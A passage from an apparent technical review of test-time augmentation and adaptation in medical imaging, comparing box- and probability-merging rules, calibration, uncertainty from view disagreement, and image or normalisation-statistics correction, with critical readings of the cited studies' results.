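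Part of the increase comes from the merging rule. Suppression keeps the highest of up to three scores, so scores tend to rise, and a threshold set for one view lets more boxes through. A higher threshold would remove some of the false alarms. The ranking of the boxes did improve, with mAP@50 rising by 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.039). But the test images were tiles cut around lesions that dentists had already marked, so they contained far less healthy bone than a full radiograph. When Oztekin and colleagues scanned whole radiographs without using the marks, the detector trained on such tiles reached an mAP@50 of only 0.373.

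The effect was much smaller on photographs of diabetic foot ulcers. In the competition that Yap and colleagues report, adding altered views and suppression to one detector raised the number of ulcers found from 1,496 to 1,507 out of 2,097, and the number of false alarms from 485 to 498. Its mAP rose from 0.617 to 0.629.

Yap and colleagues also used weighted boxes fusion, to combine different detectors rather than different views. The best single detector found 1,612 ulcers with 628 false alarms. Fusing all five types of detector reduced these to 1,277 and 198, and mAP fell from 0.694 to 0.564. The penalty for missing boxes probably explains much of this loss, because most of the detectors had already discarded boxes with scores below 0.5 or 0.7. Fusing two detectors gave the best balance between precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.762. That balance may still be wrong for a foot clinic,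 because a missed ulcer can lead to an amputation, while a false alarm requires only a second look.

In *Weighted Circle Fusion*, Yue, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared the rules directly on detections of glomeruli, the round filters of the kidney, in microscope slides from mice. Their detectors return circles, which still fit closely when the image rotates. They merged the output of five models with each rule. Recall here is averaged over the same overlap thresholds as mAP@50–95.

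| Merging rule | mAP@50–95 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (average single model) | 0.594 | 0.605 |
| Non-maximum suppression | 0.463 | 0.745 |
| Soft suppression | 0.319 | 0.722 |
| Circle fusion | 0.707 | 0.629 |

Suppression found the most glomeruli but had a worse mAP than a single model, as expected if it kept the false positives from all five models. Circle fusion had the best mAP but lost much of the recall that suppression had gained.

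However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, because circle fusion also includes a filter that the other rules lacked. The filter discards a circle only if a single model found it and its score is below 0.9. Weighted boxes fusion penalizes confident findings from a single model more heavily, and would cut a score of 0.95 from one of five models to 0.19.

The choice of rule made little difference when Solovyev and colleagues merged boxes from only two views of everyday photographs, the original and its mirror image. After they searched for the best settings for each rule, the mAP@50–95 was 0.523 with suppression, 0.521 with soft suppression and 0.526 with fusion, compared with 0.521 for the original image alone. More views produce more boxes to merge. Jaeger and colleagues show a lung CT scan on which four mirrored versions and five snapshots of a model produced 100 boxes.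 Suppression left several false alarms with scores of up to 0.83, while weighted box clustering left one false alarm, next to the correctly classified lesion. They chose this single scan as an illustration.

Some tests cannot reveal false alarms. *Mixture of Expert-Based SoftMax-Weighted Box Fusion for Robust Lesion Detection* describes a system that makes ten filtered copies of an ultrasound image and fuses their boxes. In the paper's scoring example, the system returns four boxes, and the detection counts as a success because at least one fits the lesion closely, with no penalty for the others.

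A detector built on a segmentation network can avoid box matching by merging probabilities before it forms findings. *Scale-Aware 3D Deep Learning for Robust Brain Metastasis Detection in Multimodal MRI* (2026) averages the probabilities from two fields of view, one showing more of the surrounding brain, and then turns connected regions into findings. Using both views instead of one raised F1 from 0.505 to 0.592 and reduced false alarms from about 6.2 to 2.6 per patient. These figures are for the best of several fusion weights, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

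Developers usually choose the settings for all these rules using labelled images. *nnDetection* (Baumgartner, Jäger and colleagues, 2021) automates the choice for 3D scans. It uses suppression to remove duplicates within and between neighbouring patches of a scan, and weighted box clustering to merge boxes from different models and altered views. It then tunes the settings on labelled validation cases. A new site without labels has to keep the settings from the original hospitals, even if its images make the views disagree more often.

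### Topology-guided merging

Pu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Inspired Backward-Free Framework for Test-Time Adaptation in Medical Detection*, designed a merging rule for anatomical structures. The paper calls it T3A, a name that an unrelated method for classifiers also has, and presents it as test-time adaptation. The model and its internal statistics stay fixed, though, so topology-guided merging is a form of test-time augmentation. It proceeds as follows:

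1. Resize the image so that its shorter side measures 500, 600 and so on up to 1,200 pixels. Add copies with flips, rotations, noise and crops, run the detector on all of them and map the boxes back.
2. For each organ, build a heatmap. Every box with that organ's label adds a bell-shaped bump at the centre of the box. The bump is as high as the box's score, and its width is proportional to the size of the box.
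3. Find the peaks of the heatmap that are higher than 0.05.
4. For each peak, give every box a weight equal to the height of its bump at that point, and ignore boxes with weights below 0.1.
5. Average the edges of the remaining boxes with these weights.

For boxes with centres μ, widths w and heights h, the heatmap of one organ is

$$H(x,y)=\sum_i s_i\exp\!\left[-\frac{(x-\mu_{x,i})^2}{2\sigma_{x,i}^2}-\frac{(y-\mu_{y,i})^2}{2\sigma_{y,i}^2}\right],\qquad \sigma_{x,i}=0.2\,w_i,\quad \sigma_{y,i}=0.2\,h_i$$

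In the example with three boxes, the peak is at about 121.1. The weights are 0.89, 0.54 and 0.28, and the merged edges are 100.9 and 141.6, almost the same as with weighted boxes fusion. The results differ more when the boxes disagree. A box displaced from the peak by a quarter of its width still has an overlap of 0.6 with a box of the same size centred on the peak, so weighted boxes fusion would include it at full weight, while topology-guided merging reduces its weight by more than half.

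Pu and colleagues give a formula for the edges of the merged box but none for its score. The formulas therefore do not show whether a structure found in few views gets a lower score, which determined whether the lesion in the example was kept.

### Fetal ultrasound from other centres

Pu and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of fetal ultrasound images. FUSH2 contains 3,369 images of the heart and head from two centres, 1 and 2. FCS contains two standard views of the heart from centres A and B. The ultrasound machines came from several manufacturers. Pu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on images from one centre, tested it on images from another, and reported results for nine heart structures in six such transfers.

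The table gives mAP in per cent for topology-guided merging and for methods that update the model on the new images. Tent makes the model's predictions more confident, DLTTA varies the size of the update from image to image, GraTa uses the agreement between two update directions, and TTDG-MGM matches anatomical structures across images.

| Transfer | Unadapted | Tent | DLTTA | GraTa | TTDG-MGM | Topology-guided merging |
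|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 57.20 | 46.70 | 32.13 | 66.38 | 65.57 | 75.57 |
| 2 → 1 | 64.32 | 83.47 | 47.05 | 84.91 | 86.37 | 89.37 |
| A → B | 68.04 | 67.85 | 34.38 | 69.91 | 75.27 | 83.71 |
| B → A | 77.16 | 80.28 | 44.79 | 85.42 | 84.16 | 88.00 |
| 2 → B | 75.83 | 70.79 | 42.07 | 85.43 | 89.36 | 91.74 |
| B → 2 | 63.34 | 67.01 | 34.90 | 63.66 | 69.34 | 78.37 |

Topology-guided merging scored highest in every transfer. The effect of updating the model depended heavily on the direction of transfer. Tent lost 10.5 points from centre 1 to centre 2 and gained 19 in the opposite direction, with the same type of detector. DLTTA made the detector worse in all six transfers. Tent's gain from B to 2 is doubtful, because the paper's scores for the nine structures average 61.25, not 67.01, and 61.25 is below the unadapted result.

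A second set of experiments, on FUSH2 alone, adds the parts of the method one at a time:

| Configuration | 1 → 2 | 2 → 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One view | 62.93 | 82.07 |
| All views, suppression | 72.46 | 86.25 |
| All views, heatmap and suppression | 73.20 | 86.09 |
| All views, heatmap and weighted boxes fusion | 73.44 | 87.88 |
| Full method | 75.57 | 89.37 |

In the transfer from centre 1 to centre 2, the extra views with ordinary suppression account for 9.5 of the 12.6 points gained, and the new merging rule accounts for the other 3.1. In the reverse direction, they account for 4.2 and 3.1 points. Ordinary suppression on all views already beat every model-updating method from 1 to 2, and was only 0.12 points behind the best of them from 2 to 1. The paper does not report giving the competing methods the same extra views, so its main comparison does not separate the effect of using many views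 from the effect of leaving the model unchanged.

The effects of each type of alteration are harder to separate, because Pu and colleagues often added new image sizes and new alterations together. At a single size, adding a mirrored copy to the original raised mAP only from 62.93 to 63.98. The full set of sizes and alterations raised it to 72.46. The detector had trained on mirrored images and images of varying size, so those views are safer to use here than they were for TotalSegmentator.

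The two tables report different scores for the detector without adaptation. From centre 1 to centre 2, it scores 57.20 in one table and 62.93 in the other; from centre 2 to centre 1, it scores 64.32 and 82.07. Pu and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is large enough to change the conclusions. Measured from 82.07 instead of 64.32, the gain from topology-guided merging shrinks from 25 points to 7.3, and Tent's from 19 points to 1.4. From centre 1 to centre 2, Tent lowers the score whichever baseline is used.

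The paper's text also misstates some results. It gives 89.37 as the score from centre 1 to centre 2, but the table lists that score for centre 2 to centre 1. For centre 2 to centre 1, the text gives 87.71, which is the result for a single structure. The tables are more reliable, since nearly all of their averages match the scores for the individual structures.

Pu and colleagues chose the width of the bumps and the two cut-offs using labelled images from centre 2, which were also test images. This probably inflated the result only slightly, because mAP stayed between 74.28 and 75.57 across every setting they tried. They report no confidence intervals, so it is unclear how much of the 3-point advantage over ordinary suppression would remain with other patients.

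### Malformed hearts and lesions with no fixed place

The paper justifies the method by the regular layout of anatomy, such as the constant relative positions of the ventricles and atria in the four-chamber view. However, the formulas don't use this layout, so they don't push the boxes in a malformed heart towards a normal arrangement. Each organ has its own heatmap, built only from the current patient's boxes, and no term compares the positions of different organs. The method does assume that a structure stays in the same place when software alters the image and maps the boxes back, which is as true of a malformed heart as of a healthy one.

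The detector is a greater concern than the merging rule. If it was trained mostly on normal hearts, it may mark two ventricles in every view of a heart that has only one. The heatmap would then have a high peak for a chamber that does not exist. The FCS images were collected to screen for congenital heart defects, but Pu and colleagues do not report separate results for malformed hearts.

Lesions vary in both location and number. The rule does not need a fixed location, but the varying number makes false alarms harder to discard. A fetal heart has one left ventricle, so software can keep only the strongest peak for it. It cannot do this for liver metastases, because a liver may have none or twenty. With the low cut-offs that Pu and colleagues chose, a false alarm with a score of 0.2 in a single view forms its own peak.

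Nearby lesions could also merge into one finding. Two bumps of equal height and width form a single peak when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart, or 0.4 of the box width. At that distance the boxes have an intersection over union of 0.43, so weighted boxes fusion with its usual threshold would keep them separate. Merging is rarely a problem for the chambers of the heart, because each has its own label and heatmap, but it could be for overlapping cells or clustered lesions on a radiograph. Pu and colleagues tested only normal anatomical structures, so the advantage of their rule over ordinary suppression remains unmeasured for lesions.

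## Merging class probabilities and reading uncertainty from disagreement

Merging a classifier's scores requires no box matching, but the merging rule determines how far the result can be read as a probability of disease. Comparing scores across several views also shows how much the answer changes when the image changes slightly, which a single run does not. Developers often use the spread in scores to choose which cases a person should check.

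### Four merging rules

Let $p_{m,c}$ be the probability that the model gives to class c on view m, with M views in total. The three simplest rules are

$$\text{mean: }\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{m,c}\qquad \text{vote: }\frac{\#\{m:\ c\text{ is the top class on view }m\}}{M}\qquad \text{maximum: }\max_m\,p_{m,c}$$

The fourth gives each view a weight $w_m\ge 0$, which developers fit on labelled images:

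$$\hat p_c=\frac{\sum_m w_m\,p_{m,c}}{\sum_m w_m}$$

Suppose that five views of a scan give disease probabilities of 0.90, 0.45, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.40. At a threshold of 0.5, the mean of 0.52 gives a positive result, as does the maximum of 0.90. A majority vote gives a negative result because only one view is above the threshold. If the first view has half the weight of the others, the weighted average is 0.48, which is also negative.

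Voting treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 the same, and five views can produce only six different vote shares. The maximum probability across views can only stay the same or rise as views are added, and one unusual view is enough to raise it.

The mean is never more confident than its views are on average, because views that favour different classes partly cancel out. This helps an overconfident model and can harm one that was already well calibrated. In Medeiros's experiments, extra views cut the calibration error of ResNet-18 on skin lesions from 0.196 to 0.039, but raised the error of the small convolutional network on blood cells from 0.011 to 0.136. Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same pattern on retinal photographs. Averaging 20 views reduced one model's calibration error for glaucoma from 0.171 to 0.059 but increased it for diabetic retinopathy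 from 0.045 to 0.063.

### Correct answers that merging turns wrong

In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) examined which predictions averaging changes, then proposed learned weights. They used everyday photographs and 30 views of each, made by combining two flips, five crops and three magnifications. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, averaging raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 69.37% to 71.02%, but a little over a third of the labels it changed were wrong afterwards.

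Comparing accuracy before and after merging hides these losses. If merging corrected the diagnoses of 100 patients but made 50 other patients' correct diagnoses wrong, the hospital would record only a net gain of 50 correct diagnoses.

In the new errors, crops favoured small or off-centre objects, so a "palace" was classified as a "dome". In a set of flower photographs, crops often cut off the white stamens that distinguish bougainvillea. A crop could similarly cut off a small lesion at the edge of a radiograph.

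Shanmugam and colleagues fitted either one weight per view or one for every pair of view and class. Weights for each pair need more labelled images per class, and they suited a dataset of 102 kinds of flower better than ImageNet. One network's accuracy on the flower dataset was 90.28% without extra views, 90.47% with the mean across views and 92.62% with learned weights. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the mean did slightly better than learned weights, at 76.91% against 76.75%. With a wider set of 128 alterations, taking the maximum across views lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.53% to 71.99%.

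### Calibrating a CT model from its outputs alone

Le and colleagues tested whether merging can make the scores of a closed commercial product more trustworthy. They simulated such a product by building models for lung clots (pulmonary embolism) and brain haemorrhage from Merlin, a general-purpose CT model, then freezing them and using only their output probabilities. The six types of alteration, at three strengths each, gave 18 altered copies of every scan.

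The table shows the expected calibration error, averaged over three training runs. Temperature scaling and the ensemble are comparison methods that use no altered copies.

| Method | Embolism | Haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|
| Original scan only | 0.239 | 0.051 |
| Equal weights | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| Maximum | 0.336 | 0.229 |
| Average of up to three selected views | 0.206 | 0.100 |
| Learned weight for each view | 0.159 | 0.043 |
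| Learned weight for each type, blended with the original | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| Learned weight for each copy, blended with the original | 0.109 | 0.029 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.032 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.224 | 0.031 |

The best result came from a blend that Le and colleagues call DualTTA. It first forms a weighted average p̂ of the 18 altered copies and then mixes it with the score p₀ from the original scan:

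$$\tilde p=(1-\omega)\,p_0+\omega\,\hat p$$

The labelled scans determine the weights and ω, the altered copies' share of the blend. The blend may change the predicted class only if the altered copies' combined prediction has a confidence more than 0.10 above the original's. In that case, the software applies the full ω. Otherwise, it reduces ω for that patient until the blend predicts the original class.

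Suppose ω is 0.8 and the original scan gives an embolism probability of 0.55. If the altered copies average 0.30, the confidence that there is no embolism is 0.70. That is 0.15 higher than the original's 0.55, so the full blend applies and the score falls to 0.35, changing the patient's result from positive to negative. If the copies average 0.40, their confidence is only 0.05 higher than the original's. The full blend would give 0.43, so the software reduces ω to 1/3 and the score falls only to 0.50.

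Le and colleagues present the rule as correcting overconfident errors, but it cannot reverse the most confident ones. To reverse an original score of 0.95, the copies would need a confidence above 1.05, which is impossible. The rule also protects the class only at a threshold of 0.5. If a hospital flags embolism at 0.3 or above, an original score of 0.45 and copies averaging 0.20 would blend to 0.25, which would remove the flag without triggering the rule.

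It is unclear why the blend did so much better on embolism than learned weights alone. At its full setting, the blend is a weighted average of the original and 18 copies, which the simpler method could have reproduced. The improvement from 0.159 to 0.109 must come from the rule about class changes or from how the fitting went. Results also varied widely across the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.041 for the blend and 0.030 for the second-best method, both larger than the 0.020 gap between the two methods.

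As with embolism, merging did not improve the ranking of patients for haemorrhage. The AUC stayed at about 0.94 to 0.96 whichever rule merged the scores. Better calibration also reveals little about individual patients, as the Brier score shows. This score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and the blend lowered it for embolism from 0.231 to 0.185. But 24% of the patients had an embolism, so a program that gave everyone a probability of 24% would score about 0.182, with a calibration error near zero, without using the scans. One of the retinal models of Jebeli and colleagues became better calibrated but worse at ranking. For macular degeneration, its calibration error fell from 0.276 to 0.173, while its AUC fell from 0.883 to 0.810.

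For haemorrhage, temperature scaling did nearly as well as the blend and needed only one run per scan. It divides the network's raw outputs by one fitted number, which moves all the probabilities either towards 0.5 or away from it. Le and colleagues class it as needing access to the model's internals, but with two classes anyone can calculate the value it needs from the probability p, as log(p/(1−p)).

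Temperature scaling failed for embolism, perhaps because the scores were too high overall. If the model overestimated risk at every level, a calibration error of 0.239 at a prevalence of 24% would mean an average score of about 0.48. Temperature scaling only moves scores towards or away from 0.5, so it would barely change that average. A recalibration method that can also lower all the scores might have worked, but the study did not include one.

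That comparison matters because fitting the blend also requires labelled scans. Le and colleagues used 1,838 for embolism and 2,174 for haemorrhage. A hospital with about 2,000 labelled scans could instead recalibrate the original score and avoid 18 extra runs per patient. Equal weights need no labels but helped only with embolism. Real products may also be harder to work with than the simulated ones, since some return only a yes or no.

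Labelled images can also be used for conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible classes instead of one. The set contains the right class at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time, if the labelled images used to set it up resemble the later ones. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) reports that learned merging made the sets 14% smaller on average under distribution shift, without making them less likely to contain the right class. A smaller set is more useful to a clinician, but a new hospital would again have to supply the labelled cases.

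### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

The spread across views needs no labels at all. Wang and colleagues worked out its use for medical outlines, building on earlier work by Ayhan and Berens with retinal photographs. For each pixel, they counted how often each class won across N views and computed the entropy of these shares q:

$$H=-\sum_{c}q_c\ln q_c$$

If all 20 views label a pixel as tumour, the entropy H is 0. If 15 do and 5 do not, H is 0.56, and an even split gives the maximum for two classes, 0.69. For a whole structure, the uncertainty measure is the standard deviation of its volume across views divided by the mean volume. A tumour that averages 10 ml with a standard deviation of 2 ml has a value of 0.2.

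In tests on fetal brain and brain tumour scans, pixels with higher entropy were more often wrong, and structures whose predicted volume varied more across augmented views tended to have worse outlines. Dropout, which repeats the prediction on an unaltered image while randomly switching off parts of the network, marked mainly the borders of a structure as uncertain and assigned low uncertainty to some large errors. Test-time augmentation marked more of those errors as uncertain.

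Wang and colleagues describe the spread as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the image, such as noise or the patient's position. Dropout is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what the model has learned. The two are not fully separated, because the spread also depends on the model. A network that has learned to ignore rotation produces the same prediction for every rotated view, however blurred the scan. The spread measures how sensitive one model is to one chosen set of alterations. An unsuitable alteration can also create disagreement over an easy image.

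### When every view is wrong

Suppose a hospital runs a chest radiograph model on eight views of two patients, with a threshold of 0.5 for oedema.

| | Patient A, who has oedema | Patient B, who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on eight views | 0.06, 0.08, 0.05, 0.07, 0.06, 0.09, 0.07, 0.08 | 0.35, 0.55, 0.45, 0.60, 0.40, 0.48, 0.30, 0.47 |
| Mean | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.09 |
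| Votes for oedema | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Entropy of the votes | 0 | 0.56 |
| Merged result | Wrong | Right |

A rule that sends cases with a large spread to a radiologist would pick patient B, whose result is already right, and miss patient A. The eight views of patient A agree because they share the same error, which can happen after a shift in appearance.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) identifies the same weakness in outlines of retinal blood vessels. When a model confidently labels a thin vessel as background, no rule based on uncertainty will flag its pixels for review.

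### Finding errors in practice

The spread of predictions across views does find many of the errors that a model makes with less confidence. Maganti used the variance across six views: the original, two flips, and rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. On 20 retinal test images, the variance separated wrong pixels from correct ones with an AUC of 0.881. Excluding the most uncertain quarter of the pixels in each image reduced the error rate from 6.4% for all pixels to 1.3% for those that remained.

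Dropout reached an AUC of only 0.722 in that study, but it was applied at a single point in the network. Maganti and Gowda (2026) applied it at several layers in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, and the gap on the same dataset shrank to about 0.02. They also tested a measure that takes less computation, the distance of the model's ordinary probability from 0.5. Compared with this distance, the spread was slightly better at detecting errors in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network, and worse in two. Where two people had outlined the same vessels differently, every measure performed close to chance at the disputed pixels.

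Evidence from outside datasets is limited. Maganti reports that error detection barely changed on two other retinal collections, with AUCs of 0.846 and 0.835 compared with 0.850 on the original one, but does not name the uncertainty measure used. These AUCs probably don't show how well disagreement between views detects errors, because the Dice score reported with them for the original dataset, 0.791, matches the dropout experiments and not the 0.768 obtained with altered views.

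Results for whole-image diagnoses depend on the disease and the model. Jebeli and colleagues measured uncertainty in retinal photographs using either the model's ordinary confidence or the standard deviation across 20 views. They then set aside the 10% of photographs with the highest uncertainty and measured the error rate among the rest.

| Model and disease | Errors left, ordinary confidence | Errors left, spread across views |
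|---|---|---|
| General vision transformer, macular degeneration | 18.6% | 12.2% |
| General vision transformer, glaucoma | 14.5% | 10.8% |
| General vision transformer, diabetic retinopathy | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Retinal model, macular degeneration | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Retinal model, glaucoma | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Retinal model, diabetic retinopathy | 22.2% | 28.6% |

Some of the difference may come from changes in the errors themselves rather than from how well the method found them, because the method with 20 views also replaced the model's predictions with averaged ones. The photographs came from pooled public test sets, and the study gives no separate results for a hospital that was new to the model.

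Chapagai and colleagues ran that test on the chest radiographs from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. They measured how well agreement across views separates wrong decisions from right ones, and compared it with the margin, the distance between the ordinary score and the threshold. The table gives the AUC for the convolutional network.

| Test radiographs | Positive calls, margin | Positive calls, agreement | Negative calls, margin | Negative calls, agreement |
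|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.830 | 0.720 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.697 | 0.629 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.842 | 0.719 |

Agreement did better than the margin only for positive calls at Stanford, by 0.009. For positive calls in Hanoi, agreement was slightly worse than chance. The margin was better for negative calls at all three sites, and these calls include the missed cases, such as those of oedema at Stanford.

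Combining the two measures with a formula fitted at NIH raised the AUC by at most 0.018 over the margin alone, and lowered it by 0.016 for positive calls in Hanoi. On this evidence, a hospital choosing chest radiographs for a second reading would do about as well with the score it already has, without extra computation.

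## Matching new images to the training data, in the pixels or in the normalisation layers

Merging views does little to correct an error that a new scanner causes in every view. Test-time adaptation tries to remove the cause, and its mildest forms do so without retraining the main network. Some alter the image, and others correct the network's normalisation statistics. Both treat differences from the training data as effects of the scanner, so they can also remove differences caused by disease.

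### Matching brightness and colour

Histogram matching gives each pixel the brightness that has the same rank in the training images. Let F(x) be the share of pixels that are no brighter than x. The new brightness is then

$$x'=F_{\text{train}}^{-1}\bigl(F_{\text{new}}(x)\bigr)$$

Histogram matching needs only the new image and a stored training histogram, which would have to come from the developer. It ignores where the pixels are, so it cannot move a structure, but it can change how much a lesion stands out. Suppose that lesions are the brightest tissue on a type of MRI scan and cover 2% of the pixels in the training histogram. If a patient's lesions cover 8%, only the brightest quarter of them stays as bright as a lesion, and the matching darkens the rest to the level of normal tissue. In a patient without lesions, it makes the brightest 2% of normal tissue as bright as a lesion.

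Stain matching does a similar job for tissue slides. Most slides contain two dyes, haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns the rest pink. Their shades vary between laboratories and scanners. The software estimates how much of each dye every pixel contains and recolours the slide in the training laboratory's shades. It usually estimates the slide's original shades from the slide itself, and the estimate can be wrong if there are few nuclei or a third colour, such as brown pigment. Many versions also rescale the amount of dye to a training value. Cancer nuclei are often unusually dark, so rescaling may make a slide full of them paler and weaken one sign of cancer.

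### Replacing broad patterns of brightness

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets its position. Low-frequency waves carry broad changes in brightness, and high-frequency waves carry edges and fine texture. In one method that Yu and colleagues describe, the software replaces the low-frequency amplitudes with those of a training image and keeps everything else:

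$$x'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(M\odot A_{\text{train}}+(1-M)\odot A_{\text{new}},\;P_{\text{new}}\bigr)$$

A stands for the amplitudes and P for the phases, and the mask M is 1 for low frequencies and 0 for the others. The method needs a training image or stored amplitudes, and it assumes that scanners differ mainly in the low frequencies.

Replacing the amplitudes largely preserves edges, so it is less likely to obscure a small nodule than a large, hazy lesion. Fluid that whitens one side of the chest is a broad change in brightness, so amplitudes from a healthy chest would make it fainter. Amplitudes from a patient with such fluid could add a faint shadow to a healthy chest. Yu and colleagues also mention distorted anatomy as a problem when slice thickness or scanning protocols vary.

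### Redrawing the image in the training style

A generative model can change much more than brightness because it generates a new image. One common design, CycleGAN, is trained on two unpaired collections, such as scans from the new site and scans from the training hospitals. One network converts new-site scans to the training style, while a second is trained to distinguish the converted scans from real training scans. Another is trained to recover the original from each converted scan, and this requirement should keep the patient's anatomy intact.

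Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed that this design can erase and invent tumours. They trained CycleGANs to turn one type of brain MRI (FLAIR) into another (T1). Half of the FLAIR images in every training set showed a tumour, but the share among the T1 images varied from 0 to 100%. The network removed tumours from the scans it redrew when none of the T1 training images had one, and added tumours to healthy brains when all of them did. A separate classifier detected tumours in more of the redrawn test images as the share in the T1 training images rose. The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the counts are rough.

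The network does this because its training rewards it for producing a set of images that resembles the real set, including in how often tumours appear. Turning the redrawn image back into the original does not prevent this. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, reports that CycleGAN can hide features of the original in the redrawn image. Invented lesions would be a particular risk at screening sites, because developers often train on a higher share of diseased cases than such sites see. The redrawn images also vary by chance. *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023) reports that retraining CycleGAN with identical settings changed how tumours of the hearing and balance nerve looked.

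Cohen and colleagues advise against using redrawn images for direct interpretation, for example by doctors. If the redrawing has erased a tumour, a detector that receives only the redrawn image cannot detect it either.

CycleGAN also needs many scans from the new site. *Test-Time Adaptation in Optical Coherence Tomography Using Trajectory-Aligned Time-Independent Flow* (Hucke, Pinetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to image cross-sections of the retina. A generative model learned from 24 scans, all from a high-quality device, to turn pure noise into a clean image in 100 small steps. The method treats a noisy image from a cheaper device as a partly finished image in this process. It matches the noisy image's histogram to the average histogram of the model's own unfinished images at a chosen step, runs the remaining steps,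 and passes the result to an unchanged segmentation model.

On one cheaper device, this raised the mean Dice for three signs of retinal disease from 0.391 to 0.586. Without histogram matching, the mean reached 0.508. On another device, an older generative method called DDA scored 0.341, worse than the 0.400 achieved without adaptation. DDA keeps the redrawn image close to a shrunken copy of the original, and Hucke and colleagues warn that shrinking can blur or remove small lesions.

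Their own method has no term that keeps the result close to the original. They concede it could in theory invent structures, but say they saw none in practice. They report no test on healthy eyes, where invented fluid would be easiest to recognise. Redrawing takes about 2.2 seconds per slice, or nearly five minutes for a 128-slice scan.

### A small network tuned to each scan

Karani, Erdil and colleagues (2020), in *Test-time adaptable neural networks for robust medical image segmentation*, put strict limits on how the image can change. To their knowledge, they were the first to use test-time adaptation to make medical segmentation networks work across scanners. They placed a small network with three layers in front of a segmentation network and trained the two together. At a new site, the segmentation network stays fixed, and the software tunes the three layers to each scan:

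1. The small network adjusts the contrast, and the segmentation network outlines the structures.
2. A denoising autoencoder turns the outlines into more plausible ones. It learned to do this from training outlines that Karani and colleagues had damaged by copying blocks of them to the wrong places.
3. The software changes the small network's weights to bring the original outlines closer to the plausible ones, then repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times.

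The method needs only one scan from the new site, but the developer has to supply the extra networks. Tuning took about an hour for the first scan from a new scanner. It took about 12 minutes for each later scan, because it could start from the first scan's result.

With the small network, the mean Dice on brain scans from another site rose from 0.753 to 0.800, while on heart scans it hardly changed. CycleGAN lowered both, to 0.639 for the brain and 0.167 for the heart. It beat the small network only when the type of MRI changed from T1 to T2, with a Dice of 0.813 against 0.733. Redrawing images with CycleGAN therefore seems to suit a drastic change in appearance better than an ordinary change of scanner.

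Each pixel in the small network's output depends on a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, about 5 mm across in the brain scans. So the network cannot add or move an organ, but it could alter a lesion small enough to fit inside the patch, and it can make a larger one fade by changing the contrast.

The autoencoder is the greater danger. Karani and colleagues assume that new scans contain structures similar to those in the training data, whether healthy or abnormal. If all the training outlines came from normal brains, the autoencoder would probably treat the outline of a brain deformed by a tumour as damaged, and the software would then adjust the contrast to make the outline look more normal. A plausible outline can also be wrong for an ordinary patient. When Karani and colleagues skipped the tuning and passed the brain outlines through the autoencoder 100 times, the Dice score fell from 0.753 to 0.529.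 Their tests covered organs and parts of organs, not lesions.

### Replacing the stored statistics

In many convolutional networks, the correction can take place inside the network instead. Batch normalisation rescales each feature h as follows:

$$B(h)=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

During training, the network learns γ and β. It also computes the feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ over each batch (a group of images processed together) and keeps running averages of both. In normal use, it normalises every image with these averages. Re-estimation replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of the new images, which requires no labels, training data or changes to the weights.

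To see why this can work, suppose that a new scanner changes a feature from h to ah + b, where a is positive. The mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so

$$\frac{(ah+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The scanner's effect cancels out. If the scanner changes bright and dark areas differently, it cancels only in part.

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) proposes mixing the old and new statistics. For n new images, the mixed mean is

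$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

and the variance is mixed in the same way. N sets how many images the stored values count for. With N = 16, a single new image has a weight of 1/17, or about 6%, and 16 new images have a weight of one half.

### One patient at a time

Hospitals usually want a result as soon as each scan arrives, so the normalisation statistics often have to be estimated from a single image (n = 1). The network averages over positions as well as images, so one image still supplies many values. But in the last layers of ResNet-18, an image 224 pixels wide has only 49 positions, all from the same patient.

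Subtracting each patient's own mean can hide widespread disease. If a feature averages 0 throughout a normal liver and 4 throughout a fatty one, both average 0 after the subtraction. Mixing in the stored values prevents this but weakens the correction. With N = 16, one scan removes only about 6% of a shift in the mean. Waiting for more patients gives steadier statistics, but *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* points out that clinics often need an answer for one patient immediately.

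Detectors process large images, so only a few fit into a training batch, and many versions of Faster R-CNN keep the normalisation statistics from earlier training on everyday photographs rather than computing them from scans. Re-estimating these statistics would change the detector's behaviour even on scans from its home hospital, so anyone who wants to do this should first check that it does no harm there.

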